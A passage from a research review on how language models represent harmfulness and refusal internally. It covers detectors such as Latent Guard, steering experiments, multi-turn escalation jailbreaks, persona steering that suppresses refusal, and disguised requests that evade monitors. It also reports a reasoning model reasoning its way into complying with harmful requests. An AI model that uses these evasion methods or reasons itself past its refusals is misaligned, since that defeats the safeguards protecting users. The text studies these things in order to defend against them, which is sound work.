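For the cluster measure averaged over layers, the median value of $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the decision token, compared with 0.45 for each model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal. The reading at the end of the request is therefore only weakly related to whether that particular model refuses. At the decision token, readings in the lower layers were equally independent of the model's refusals, but they began to follow them 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the layers.

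This supports Zhao and colleagues' division between the two tokens in many more models. But any classifier that sees only the text would also score zero, so the test does not show how well the reading measures harm.

### Steering the two directions apart

Clusters show only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the decision token. In Llama 2, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two directions' roles from refusals alone.

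The *reply inversion task* avoids this because recognizing harm and refusing lead to different answers. The researchers asked the model whether each request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answers "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

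The cake example is limited evidence because a direction that simply favours negative words would also leave "No" unchanged. The conference slides by Zhao and colleagues include a stronger example with a harmful request, for which the unsteered answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

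A commenter on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallow, mainly producing words of refusal that fit the context. The researcher said that when steered models were not told to choose between two words, they sometimes declined to answer and sometimes gave an answer similar to "No".

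The steering result has replicated only in part. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction flipped 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. A stricter test on Llama compared the harm direction with a random direction of matched strength. In that test, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct is therefore stronger than the evidence that the harmfulness direction controls a model's judgement of harm.

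Zhao and colleagues also found that prompts designed to get past refusal lowered the refusal readings overall, but the harmfulness readings stayed high for some types of these prompts. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions changed its behaviour but had little effect on its harmfulness readings.

### Latent Guard

If the harmfulness signal persists even when the model fails to refuse, it should make a good detector. Zhao and colleagues built one called *Latent Guard*, which averages $d_\ell$ over all layers at the last token of the request and flags the request if the result is at least zero. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, on prompts that a chat model had failed to refuse. On persuasive prompts that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Across the other types of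 prompt, the two performed roughly equally well.

Mishra and colleagues rebuilt Latent Guard using the original method, which takes about 100 refused harmful requests and 100 accepted harmless ones per model. They tested it on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Some harmful requests were in slang or came with a justification, and some harmless ones used violent words, as in a plan to "assassinate procrastination". For a fair comparison, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the chat model refused, typically about one in twenty.

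| Detector | Harmful requests flagged (median over 15 models) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | 23% |
| Word-count classifier, no language model | 24% |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 31% |
| The chat model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 40% |
| Latent Guard's formula at the decision token | 44% |

The word-count classifier and the linear probe had 2,000 training examples of each kind, far more than Latent Guard had. But giving Latent Guard the same amount of data raised its result only to 24 per cent. In its published form, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the model's refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and it did not catch more in any of them. Llama Guard 3 outperformed it in every model.

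The conflict with the original comparison is partly due to method. Zhao and colleagues used each detector's own threshold and, for the persuasive prompts, counted only cases that the model had failed to refuse, which favours a detector with a low threshold. They did include harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, but this does not hold the false-alarm rate constant across detectors.

Moving the formula to the decision token nearly doubled the detections, but there it mostly measures the model's inclination to refuse. A refusal direction at that token performed about equally well. Much of the apparent gain over the model's refusals came from replies that the researchers' list of refusal phrases had missed. The list had counted 135 audited replies to harmful requests as answers, but only 13 of them gave harmful help. A detector at the decision token can pick up early signs of a partial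 refusal, but it is not an independent check on a model with no inclination to refuse.

#### Requests wrapped in an argument

The overall figures do not separately show the results for the type of rewording most like filler, which surrounds the harmful request with a legitimate-sounding argument. The chat models refused only 4.7 per cent of these requests. Most detectors applied at the last token of the request did better, though even the best caught only 26 per cent. The harmfulness signal therefore held up better than refusal here, as the view predicts.

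The argument also lowered Latent Guard's AUROC in all 15 models, by 0.10 to 0.37. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind and applied to the same token showed no such drop. The information was apparently still present but no longer lay along the line between Latent Guard's two averages.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a later detector, HERALD, which also stores one direction per layer but tracks how the reading changes from layer to layer. HERALD had an F1 of 98.4 on adversarial prompts, compared with 96.9 for guard models. Latent Guard's weak results may therefore come from its particular formula, though the two tests used different prompts.

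### What refusal depends on

A model could represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions and still use the harmfulness signal to decide whether to refuse. A steady signal would then normally produce consistent refusals, so this view can explain missed refusals only if something stops the signal from triggering a refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson studied what four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters use to decide whether to refuse. The central experiment used OLMo 3 7B and 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request to plan an embezzlement and a request to handle an employer's money honestly. Copying internal activity from the model's run on one request into its run on the other changed the readings for both refusal and moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of that activity along a few directions associated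 with moral content and measured what fraction of the full change remained.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the change in refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Fraction of the change in moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the change in refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a narrow cue for harm, and not on much of the moral information that the model uses when asked for a judgement. The gap between the two rows is uncertain because there were only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related comparison included zero.

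The other models do not all fit this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the change in refusal and 0.79 of the change in judgement, so refusal in that model used broad moral content. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, and the evidence for GPT-OSS 20B was only correlational. OLMo is also an unusual basis for conclusions about refusal, because it refused only about 17 per cent of the most clearly harmful requests in one test.

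The results only partly support the view. Much of OLMo's moral information could survive in a long input without helping the model refuse. But its refusals do depend on harm, so the experiment gives no reason to expect them to fall while the harm cue stays strong.

Many details about a request may be available at its own words but lost at the decision token, where the reply begins. In all four models, activations at the decision token varied along the equivalent of only about 9 to 15 dimensions, compared with more than 33 at ordinary text tokens. Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether longer inputs make this loss worse.

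### Blocking refusal late in the network

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) looked for a point where a refusal that has already formed can fail to reach the reply. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. They found a direction for a compliant *persona* (the character the model adopts) by contrasting instructions to act compliantly with opposite instructions. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful prompts.

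Under a compliant persona, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. Strengthening the refusal direction at layer 14 raised the rate to only 2.6 per cent. Strengthening it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8 per cent, and at layers 22 and 24 together to 65.5 per cent. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks refusal after the model has computed it.

Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8 per cent, but the researchers had just added the direction at that layer, so this mostly undid their intervention. Removing it at layer 18 could not have helped, because the addition came later. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9 per cent, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6 per cent. In Qwen, the persona had lowered refusals from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent, and removing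 the direction at layer 22 raised them to 75.7 per cent.

Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. When Zhong and Li added the persona direction, 56 per cent of Llama's replies were incoherent or otherwise degraded, and 42 per cent bypassed refusal. Such strong steering may disrupt more than refusal. They also did not measure the harmfulness signal at the end of the request, so their results show that refusal can fail late but do not directly show that the signal survives.

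A more specific version of the same explanation involves attention heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that prompts designed to evade refusal suppress some safety-related heads while others continue to carry information about harm. Disabling eight of the suppressed heads in Llama 3 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 95 per cent. A detector that used the surviving information performed competitively with other methods. If ordinary filler affected the same few heads, refusals could fall sharply while most of the harmfulness signal remained. However, the experiments tested deliberate attacks rather than ordinary filler, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

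### Prompts that lower the harmfulness reading

The strongest evidence against this view comes from *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that some prompts lower the harmfulness reading itself. The study computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using Zhao and colleagues' choice of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28.

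They then took three types of disguised request that had succeeded in getting harmful answers. At layer 27 of Llama, each type left a different pattern:

| Type of disguise | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | High | Low |
| Rewording the request to sound acceptable | Below zero | High |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Low | Low |

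Only the role-play prompts fit the view that the model registers harm but does not refuse. Code made harmful requests look much like harmless ones at the end of the prompt, so there was little left to measure along the harmfulness direction. Rewording moved the harmfulness reading below zero. The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, where role-play and reworded requests both had moderate to high readings along the two directions at one late layer.

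Llama answered the reworded requests despite a high refusal reading, which also counts against the idea that a high reading leads to refusal. The two directions don't capture everything that affects the reply. The missing factors could include other refusal directions or a late block of the kind that Zhong and Li describe.

#### Harm that reappears in the reply

Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed new harmfulness and refusal directions there. The harmfulness reading rose to about the level of ordinary harmful replies for role-play and reworded requests, and to a moderate level for code. They interpret this as the model recognising harmful content while writing it, even when it had not recognised the request as harmful.

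This doesn't necessarily mean that the original signal survived, because the model can compute a new one from the harmful text in the reply alone. Still, the finding suggests that a monitor could catch some requests after the reply begins that it would miss at the end of the prompt.

The signal can also weaken while a model writes. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had been further trained on harmless reasoning problems. The model's harmfulness reading fell at sentences where it reasoned towards complying with a harmful request. Before the reasoning began, a direction computed from prompt tokens gave the harmful requests strongly positive readings, while one computed from reply tokens gave them negative readings. The reading fell during reasoning with both methods, so the fall was more reliable than the starting level.

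#### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

HARC is also the name of a training method based on these findings. If a model detects harm without refusing, strengthening the link should help. On harmful prompts, the method applies the penalty

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and $m$ is a target value. The penalty disappears only when both readings reach the target. A similar penalty applies to the start of the reply, and other parts of the training teach explicit refusals while limiting changes on harmless prompts.

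Chua and colleagues measured how often four types of disguised request produced a harmful answer:

| Type of disguise | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 47.0% → 6.0% | 74.8% → 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% → 1.0% | 72.8% → 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% → 1.0% | 63.7% → 1.0% |
| Computer code | 35.0% → 29.0% | 41.7% → 34.0% |

Code was by far the hardest case, which fits the explanation that training can amplify a harmfulness reading only if one is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the success rate for code fell from 68.8 to 24.2 per cent, so this limit does not always hold. Mistaken refusals did not rise much on either of two tests, and on one they fell from 10.9 to 3.5 per cent in the smaller Llama.

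The effect of linking the two directions is harder to isolate. In the smaller Llama, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the average success rate from 43.0 to 15.7 per cent, while HARC reduced it to 9.2 per cent. Nearly two thirds of HARC's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from code, where the link should have helped least. In Qwen, HARC's advantage was larger and came mostly from the other three types. The results support training on internal readings, but they do not show that a missing link caused the original failures.

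### What the view predicts for a buried request

For a harmful request with $N$ tokens of filler, let $D_h(N)$ be its average harmfulness reading minus the average for harmless inputs of the same length and layout. Let $D_r(N)$ be the same difference for the refusal reading at the decision token. The view predicts that as $N$ grows,

$$\frac{D_h(N)}{D_h(0)} \approx 1 \qquad \text{while} \qquad \frac{D_r(N)}{D_r(0)} \text{ falls.}$$

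The comparison with harmless inputs is necessary because activations can shift with length whether or not the text is harmful, as Ronchetti's results suggest. If dilution weakens the harmfulness signal itself, both ratios should fall.

The result also depends on where the filler goes. If the filler comes after the request, the causal mask prevents it from changing the reading at the harmful words, so a steady reading there is not evidence for this view over dilution. The last token of the user's message is then part of the filler, so a reading at that token tests whether the model has carried information about the harm forward to it.

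Putting the filler before the request gives a sharper test, because the user's message then ends with the harmful request and only a few template tokens separate the harmfulness reading from the refusal reading. The tokens where these readings are taken can both attend to the same filler. If harmfulness stayed steady and refusal fell, the loss would have to occur over those last few tokens. Dilution could still be the cause, but it would be weakening the transfer from harmfulness to refusal rather than the harmfulness signal at the request.

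None of these studies of harmfulness and refusal systematically varied the amount of surrounding text. Zhao and colleagues used plain requests and prompts designed to evade refusal, Reblitz-Richardson used short matched pairs, and Zhong and Li changed the model's activations directly. Mishra and colleagues and Chua and colleagues compared ways of rewording or disguising requests. Some of these add text, but they also change how the request reads. Measurements over many turns of conversation and experiments with added neutral instructions come closer to testing the effect of the amount of surrounding text.

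In HARC, role-play prompts lowered refusal but left the harmfulness signal high, while code lowered both. Ordinary filler might act like either, and it is risky to assume which. Refusals would drop in both cases, so only a separate harmfulness reading at each filler length can distinguish them.

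## The view that harmfulness is judged over the whole context

On the third view, the harmfulness of a request depends on its context, so a lower reading can be correct. "Write a note threatening my neighbour" is a harmful instruction when a user gives it to a chatbot, but the same sentence is much less harmful when a user wants it translated into French for a police statement. If the model's activations follow that difference, the reading should be lower for the translation request. The dilution view and the view that models register harm without acting on it both assume that a harmful request is equally harmful wherever it appears, which implies that a lower reading always means something went wrong.

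### The item and the task

A request often contains an *item*, which is a piece of text, and a *task*, which is what the user wants done with it. Philosophers of language draw a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to online moderation. People who argue against hate speech often quote it, so a classifier that treats mention as use can flag their rebuttals.

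Single words are an even poorer guide to harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that the internal relevance of words such as "knife" to the model changed depending on whether they appeared in neutral, harmful or positive sentences. Experts in biology use many of the same terms as people who want to cause harm. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes that react to single terms therefore raise false alarms, and requiring evidence from several parts of the text reduces them.

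Human judgements of whole requests also depend on context. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *CASE-Bench*, asked people whether it was safe for a model to answer queries in different contexts, and found a large effect of context (p < 0.0001). The public dataset, from Stanford AIMS Lab, pairs each of 450 queries with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 annotators judged each pairing. The correct label for the same query can therefore change with context, but this doesn't show whether a model's activations change too.

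Researchers disagree about how to label a harmless task that contains harmful content. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts it as a mistake when a model refuses to translate a question about making a toxic gas, because translation is a benign task. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), which covers nine frontier models, treats compliance with such tasks as a safety gap. It argues that a professional translator would decline the material and that people have been prosecuted over translations of extremist content. A probe that follows one convention will seem to make errors when judged by the other.

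Harm can also arise from a combination of harmless parts. Questions about when a neighbour leaves for work, where she parks and how long a tracking device's battery lasts are each ordinary, but together they suggest stalking. No span of that conversation is harmful by itself, so there is no harmful share to calculate. This is a particular problem for monitors that score each message separately. The labelling scale in *TRACE* (2026) has a grade for cases where the pattern of turns points towards harm but a helpful answer to the current turn would not itself be harmful.

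Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, put the effect of context into a formula. They wanted to detect malicious instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads, such as an order to send someone money. For sentence $s_j$ in a document $s$ that the agent retrieved for a user's query $q$, they compute

$$\phi([q;\, s]) - \phi([q;\, s_{-j}])$$

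where $\phi$ turns text into a vector and $s_{-j}$ is the document without that sentence. The difference measures what the sentence adds to this particular query and document. A classifier that used it together with the vector for the sentence alone outperformed existing defences on usefulness, security or both. Because $\phi$ is a separate text-embedding model, the result does not show what a chat model represents. The method in *Get my drift?* (2024) makes a similar comparison inside the chat model. It subtracts the activations after the model has read only the user's task from those after it has also read the attached data, to detect whether an instruction in the data has become a task.

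A direct test of the whole-context view would place the same harmful and harmless items inside several tasks and compute, for each task $t$,

$$D_t = \bar{x}(\text{harmful items in } t) - \bar{x}(\text{harmless items in } t)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If the model represents an item's harm independently of the task, $D_t$ should be roughly the same for every task. If it judges item and task together, $D_t$ should vary, and it should shrink for tasks that make the item harmless.

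### Tasks and items in Llama 3.1 8B

Maskey, Dras and Naseem used a design close to this one in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They placed harmful sentences, benign sentences, and safe sentences with alarming words inside tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and rephrasing. They started with five tasks and later expanded to twelve, with 3,725 prompts. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the final token and used GPT-4o to classify each reply as an answer or a refusal.

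The task strongly affected how often the model refused. Six of the tasks had 186 benign prompts each, as well as harmful ones. Adding together the refusals that the researchers counted as mistaken and those they counted as justified gives these totals:

| Task | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | 2 |
| Label the parts of speech | 3 |
| Shuffle the letters | 8 |
| Continue the passage | 67 |
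| Draft a message from the text | 71 |
| Reply to the text | 80 |

The model rarely refused when the task had a narrow, mechanical answer, and refused far more often when it had to write new text that could repeat or extend the harm. Some tasks did not fit this pattern. The model refused 37 per cent of benign translation prompts and 28 per cent of benign sentiment-analysis prompts (fewer than 50 of each), and 24 per cent of 645 benign requests for keywords.

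#### Clusters by task

To see how the activations were organised, the researchers used the *silhouette score*. For one prompt it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to other prompts in the same group and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. With prompts grouped by task, the average score peaked at 0.45 at layer 12. With prompts inside each task grouped by whether the model refused, it peaked in a later layer at only 0.17. Prompts that the model had mistakenly refused lay among the other prompts for the same task, away from the harmful requests it had refused. Grouping by task gave a similar peak in Gemma 3 4B (0.45) and a higher one in Qwen2.5 7B (0.55).

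At the final token, then, the task influences the activation more than the coming refusal does. This fits the whole-context view but is weak evidence for it. All prompts for a task share the same instruction, so almost any representation of the text would group them. A linear probe could already identify the task with 80 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99 per cent by layer 6.

A silhouette score can also be low when the signal is strong. Suppose two groups of points have a standard deviation of one unit in each of 4,096 dimensions, and their centres are 10 units apart. A linear probe could separate them almost perfectly, but the silhouette score would be only about 0.006, because the typical distance is about 90.5 units within a group and 91.1 between groups. The score of 0.17 therefore does not show that information about refusal was weak. The researchers also did not calculate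 a score for harmful against harmless items within a task.

#### A shared direction across tasks

The directions for refused harmful requests are evidence against a strong form of the view. For each task, the researchers computed a version of $D_t$ that runs from harmless prompts the model answered to harmful prompts it refused. A single direction captured 79.7 per cent of these directions in Llama, 78.9 per cent in Qwen and 73.5 per cent in Gemma. Much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was therefore the same across tasks. But the calculation omits harmful prompts that the model agreed to process, which are the cases where the task is most likely to have changed the judgement.

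For mistaken refusals, a single direction captured only 46.9 per cent in Llama, but 74.6 per cent in Qwen and 67.3 per cent in Gemma. The contrast was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, so the finding that mistaken refusals depend on the task rests mainly on Llama.

Steering gave a similar result in Llama. Removing the general refusal direction reduced justified refusals from 65 to 20 per cent and mistaken ones from 55 to 25 per cent. Steering separately for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and left justified refusals at 30 per cent. Information about the task helps to correct mistaken refusals, but a model can use it without losing information about the item. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a method for separating a request's goal from its framing in the activations, and reports signals for the two at different depths. A reading at one layer may therefore follow the framing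 while a reading at another follows the goal.

### Requests in gradually escalating conversations

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studies conversations that escalate gradually towards a harmful goal, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o conducted the conversations with three automated methods. It made 20 attempts per goal, each with at most ten turns.

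The researchers trained harmfulness directions on 100 harmful and 100 benign goals, paired by topic, and tested them on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another collection. They took activations from eight layers at the last token of the user's message and at the next token, the marker that ends the user's turn. The two positions follow Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the end of a request and the template after it. The marker comes slightly before the decision token.

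To separate the effect of the current message from the effect of the history, they presented the material in four ways:

| Presentation | What the model reads | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | All turns up to the current one | Harm that builds up over the conversation |
| No history | The current user message alone | Harm in that message |
| Neutral history | The harmful goal, stated openly after benign filler turns of similar number and length | The effect of coming late in a conversation |
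| Compressed history | The whole conversation inside one user message | The effect of dividing the text into turns |

They also presented each goal alone, as a single message.

Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they progressed. The AUROC was substantially higher for middle and late turns than for early ones, especially with two of the three escalation methods. It was consistently highest with the full history and generally fell when the history was removed or compressed. The signal was clearest in the middle and late layers. It is unclear which token position the main result applies to, because the rise over the conversation is at the end-of-turn marker according to the abstract, but the harmfulness analyses use the last token of the message according to the methods section.

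The lower AUROC without the history supports the whole-context view, since removing the history should have made little difference if the current message carried all the information about harm. The result for compressed history complicates this. Compression keeps all the words and changes only how they are divided into turns, so the signal seems to depend on the format of the conversation as well as its content.

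#### The condition with benign filler

The neutral history condition is the closest to a direct test of whether benign text weakens the signal. Husieva and Alvarez plot its AUROC but do not state or discuss the value in the text. They found that the full history always worked best, which implies that the neutral history did worse. However, the two conditions differ in the final message as well as the history, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of filler.

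A fairer comparison is between a goal after filler and the same goal alone. The text compares them only indirectly, through the directions computed from each. The direction from goals after filler varied more than the direction from escalating conversations and was less reliable in early layers. The direction from goals alone had the same weaknesses, so the filler may not have caused them. Even a clear result would cover only a handful of turns, far less text than the 32,768 words that Chen and colleagues used with guard models.

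#### Harmfulness and the outcome of the conversation

Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction at the end-of-turn marker that points from conversations that failed to obtain harmful help toward those that succeeded. It aligned only weakly with the harmfulness directions, and they conclude that the successful conversations do not work by hiding harm from the model. This conclusion fits the view that models register harm without acting on it at least as well as it fits the whole-context view. The direction is only a stand-in for refusal, because its labels come from a score for the last reply and do not record whether the model refused at earlier turns.

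The harmfulness direction also depended on how the conversation escalated. Directions found with one escalation method worked moderately well on conversations that used another, but the directions had only low to moderate cosine similarity. A probe for a single fixed direction could therefore miss harm that another direction would reveal.

### Other explanations for the rising signal

Later turns may simply be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge. In a conversation that escalates gradually, later messages are closer to the harmful goal, so they should be easier to classify even without the earlier ones. The lower AUROC without history suggests that explicitness is not the whole explanation, but it does not show what the history adds.

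A longer conversation may make its subject clearer. The benign test goals include questions about Napoleon's invasion of Russia and entry fees for the Grand Canyon, while many of the harmful ones concern crime, weapons or prejudice. A direction that partly tracks sensitive subjects would therefore separate these groups well. The researchers paired their training goals by topic to reduce this problem, but did not pair the test goals.

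*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes learned such shortcuts, relying on surface patterns that did not carry over to unfamiliar data. In three models, harmful prompts and cleaned-up versions of them formed similar clusters in the activations, even though the models could classify the prompts accurately when asked directly.

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, measured how activations move during a conversation. If $x_k$ is the activation at turn $k$, the total path length is

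$$\sum_k \lVert x_{k+1} - x_k \rVert$$

The path was much longer for attacks that built trust, changed direction and then escalated than for benign conversations. Adding five features of the movement raised detection from 76.2 to 93.8 per cent on synthetic conversations. The history clearly contained useful information, but a harmless conversation that often changes subject might also produce a long path.

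A stronger test would match each escalating conversation with a harmless one on the same subject, with equally explicit messages, so that only the combination of messages differed. Husieva and Alvarez also did not run a causal test by changing the activations, so their results do not show that the models use the accumulated signal to decide how to reply.

### The same reply with more or less history

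Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, controlled for explicitness by keeping the words fixed. They took five gradually escalating conversations that each ended in a harmful reply, and ran that reply through the model after different amounts of history, from the last user message alone to the full conversation. Any change in the activations at the reply's tokens therefore had to come from the text before it.

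They did this with Llama 3 8B and with a version that other researchers had trained to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content. For each model, they trained a small neural network probe on tokens from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign exchanges. The probes classified 99.7 and 99.9 per cent of test tokens correctly. These figures may be too high, because the researchers describe splitting the data by token, which would allow tokens from the same reply to appear in both the training and test sets.

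As the researchers added more conversation history, the probes classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the largest drop came when they added the first earlier exchange. With the full history, the probes rated the replies as more benign than harmful. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the harmful content, the probes classified many more of the same tokens as harmful.

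Putting the whole history into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the division into turns hardly mattered here. Hiding the model's own earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness reading for a passage depends on what came before it. It does not show whether the model reinterpreted the passage or the extra text diluted the signal, because the direct request was much shorter than the conversation it replaced. Testing an equally long history on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations, since unrelated text should have less effect if the history changes the meaning of the reply.

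### Why request tokens and reply tokens can disagree

Harm became easier to detect over the conversation in Husieva and Alvarez's study but harder in Bullwinkel and colleagues'. The two results are compatible, partly because the model is doing different things at the tokens involved. At the end of a user's message, it has to prepare a response to what the user wants, and an escalating conversation provides increasing evidence of what that is. Inside a reply, it is predicting the next word of an explanation it has already begun, and the same words can continue a harmful exchange after a blunt harmful request or a calm discussion after earlier calm turns.

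The studies also measured the signal differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a fixed probe on single exchanges and counted the tokens it classified as harmful. Husieva and Alvarez computed new directions from long conversations and measured how well these ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones (AUROC). Suppose that, over a conversation, the average score falls from 4 to 1 for harmful inputs and from 0 to −4 for harmless ones. A probe with a threshold of 2 would stop flagging the average harmful input, even though the gap between the groups grew from 4 to 5. If the spread of scores within each group stayed the same, the AUROC would rise.

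Reply tokens do not always look benign. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness reading rose once a model began answering certain disguised requests. They used single prompts and computed their directions from reply tokens, so a long history may explain the difference.

The choice of signal can matter even when researchers read it at the same place. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal measures on prompts containing malicious instructions hidden in documents. In Qwen3.6 35B, a measure of attention from the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.949 for instructions that the model followed and 0.691 for those it did not. A probe at the final prompt token, trained to detect whether such an instruction was present, had AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.898. The attention measure mainly reflected whether the instruction had influenced the model, while the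 probe mainly reflected whether the model had encountered it.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

A fixed probe works only if its direction keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this can fail for factuality and ethics. They trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. For a set of questions $q_i$, they measured

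$$\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. The total is positive when true answers score higher.

In one test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two questions with reversed answers. False answers then scored higher overall than true ones along the factuality direction, and a direction for ethics reversed too. Both directions may have tracked which answer the conversation called for instead of truth or ethics. To address this, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data for factuality. During a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, the improved direction still reversed for questions about consciousness, but its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

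The model's answers followed a similar pattern. After that conversation, its accuracy fell from 86 to 36 per cent on the consciousness questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general science questions. In a scripted argument between two models, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects had a much weaker effect. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion version, so tests on small models may understate the changes in larger ones.

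Lampinen and colleagues did not test a harmfulness direction. If one behaves the same way, the relevance of the surrounding text should matter more than its length. Ten pages about Roman roads would barely change the direction's reading for a threatening note, while a short exchange that gets the model to play a role could change it greatly. An explicit fictional frame, such as a crime novel, might have less effect than playing a role.

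Dilution predicts that the ten pages would weaken the harmfulness signal more, and the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested did miss many harmful spans in unrelated Wikipedia text. A change in the spans' meaning cannot easily explain these misses, but the models could have missed the spans because they judged each document as a whole.

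## What does the damage: length, share, position or extra instructions

The three views imply different causes of failure in long inputs. If benign text dilutes the signal, the harmful share of the input should matter most. If models register harm without acting on it, failures should come from whatever interferes with refusing, and a short competing instruction could be enough. If models judge the whole context, the content of the surrounding text should matter more than its amount.

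These causes are hard to separate because the harmful share is the amount of harmful text divided by the length of the input, so any two of these quantities determine the third. Adding filler to a fixed request makes the input longer and the share smaller. Keeping the share fixed as the input grows requires more harmful text, which Chen and colleagues supplied in their control by repeating a harmful span. The measured effect of length therefore depends on whether the experiment held the share or the amount of harmful text fixed.

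### Harmful sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied input length and harmful share separately. They gave numbered lists of unrelated sentences to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked which sentences were harmful. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or about 20 to 200 sentences, and the harmful share ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. They tested hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and ran each setting 128 times with different sentences.

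The models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences when those sentences made up more of a list of fixed length, and a smaller fraction when the list grew but their share stayed the same. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B showed similar patterns at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. In another test, adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones constant also lowered recall.

These results fit dilution, but the effect of length at a fixed share could also arise because the model has to write a much longer answer. At a share of 0.25, a 600-token list contains about 5 harmful sentences, while a 6,000-token list contains about 50.

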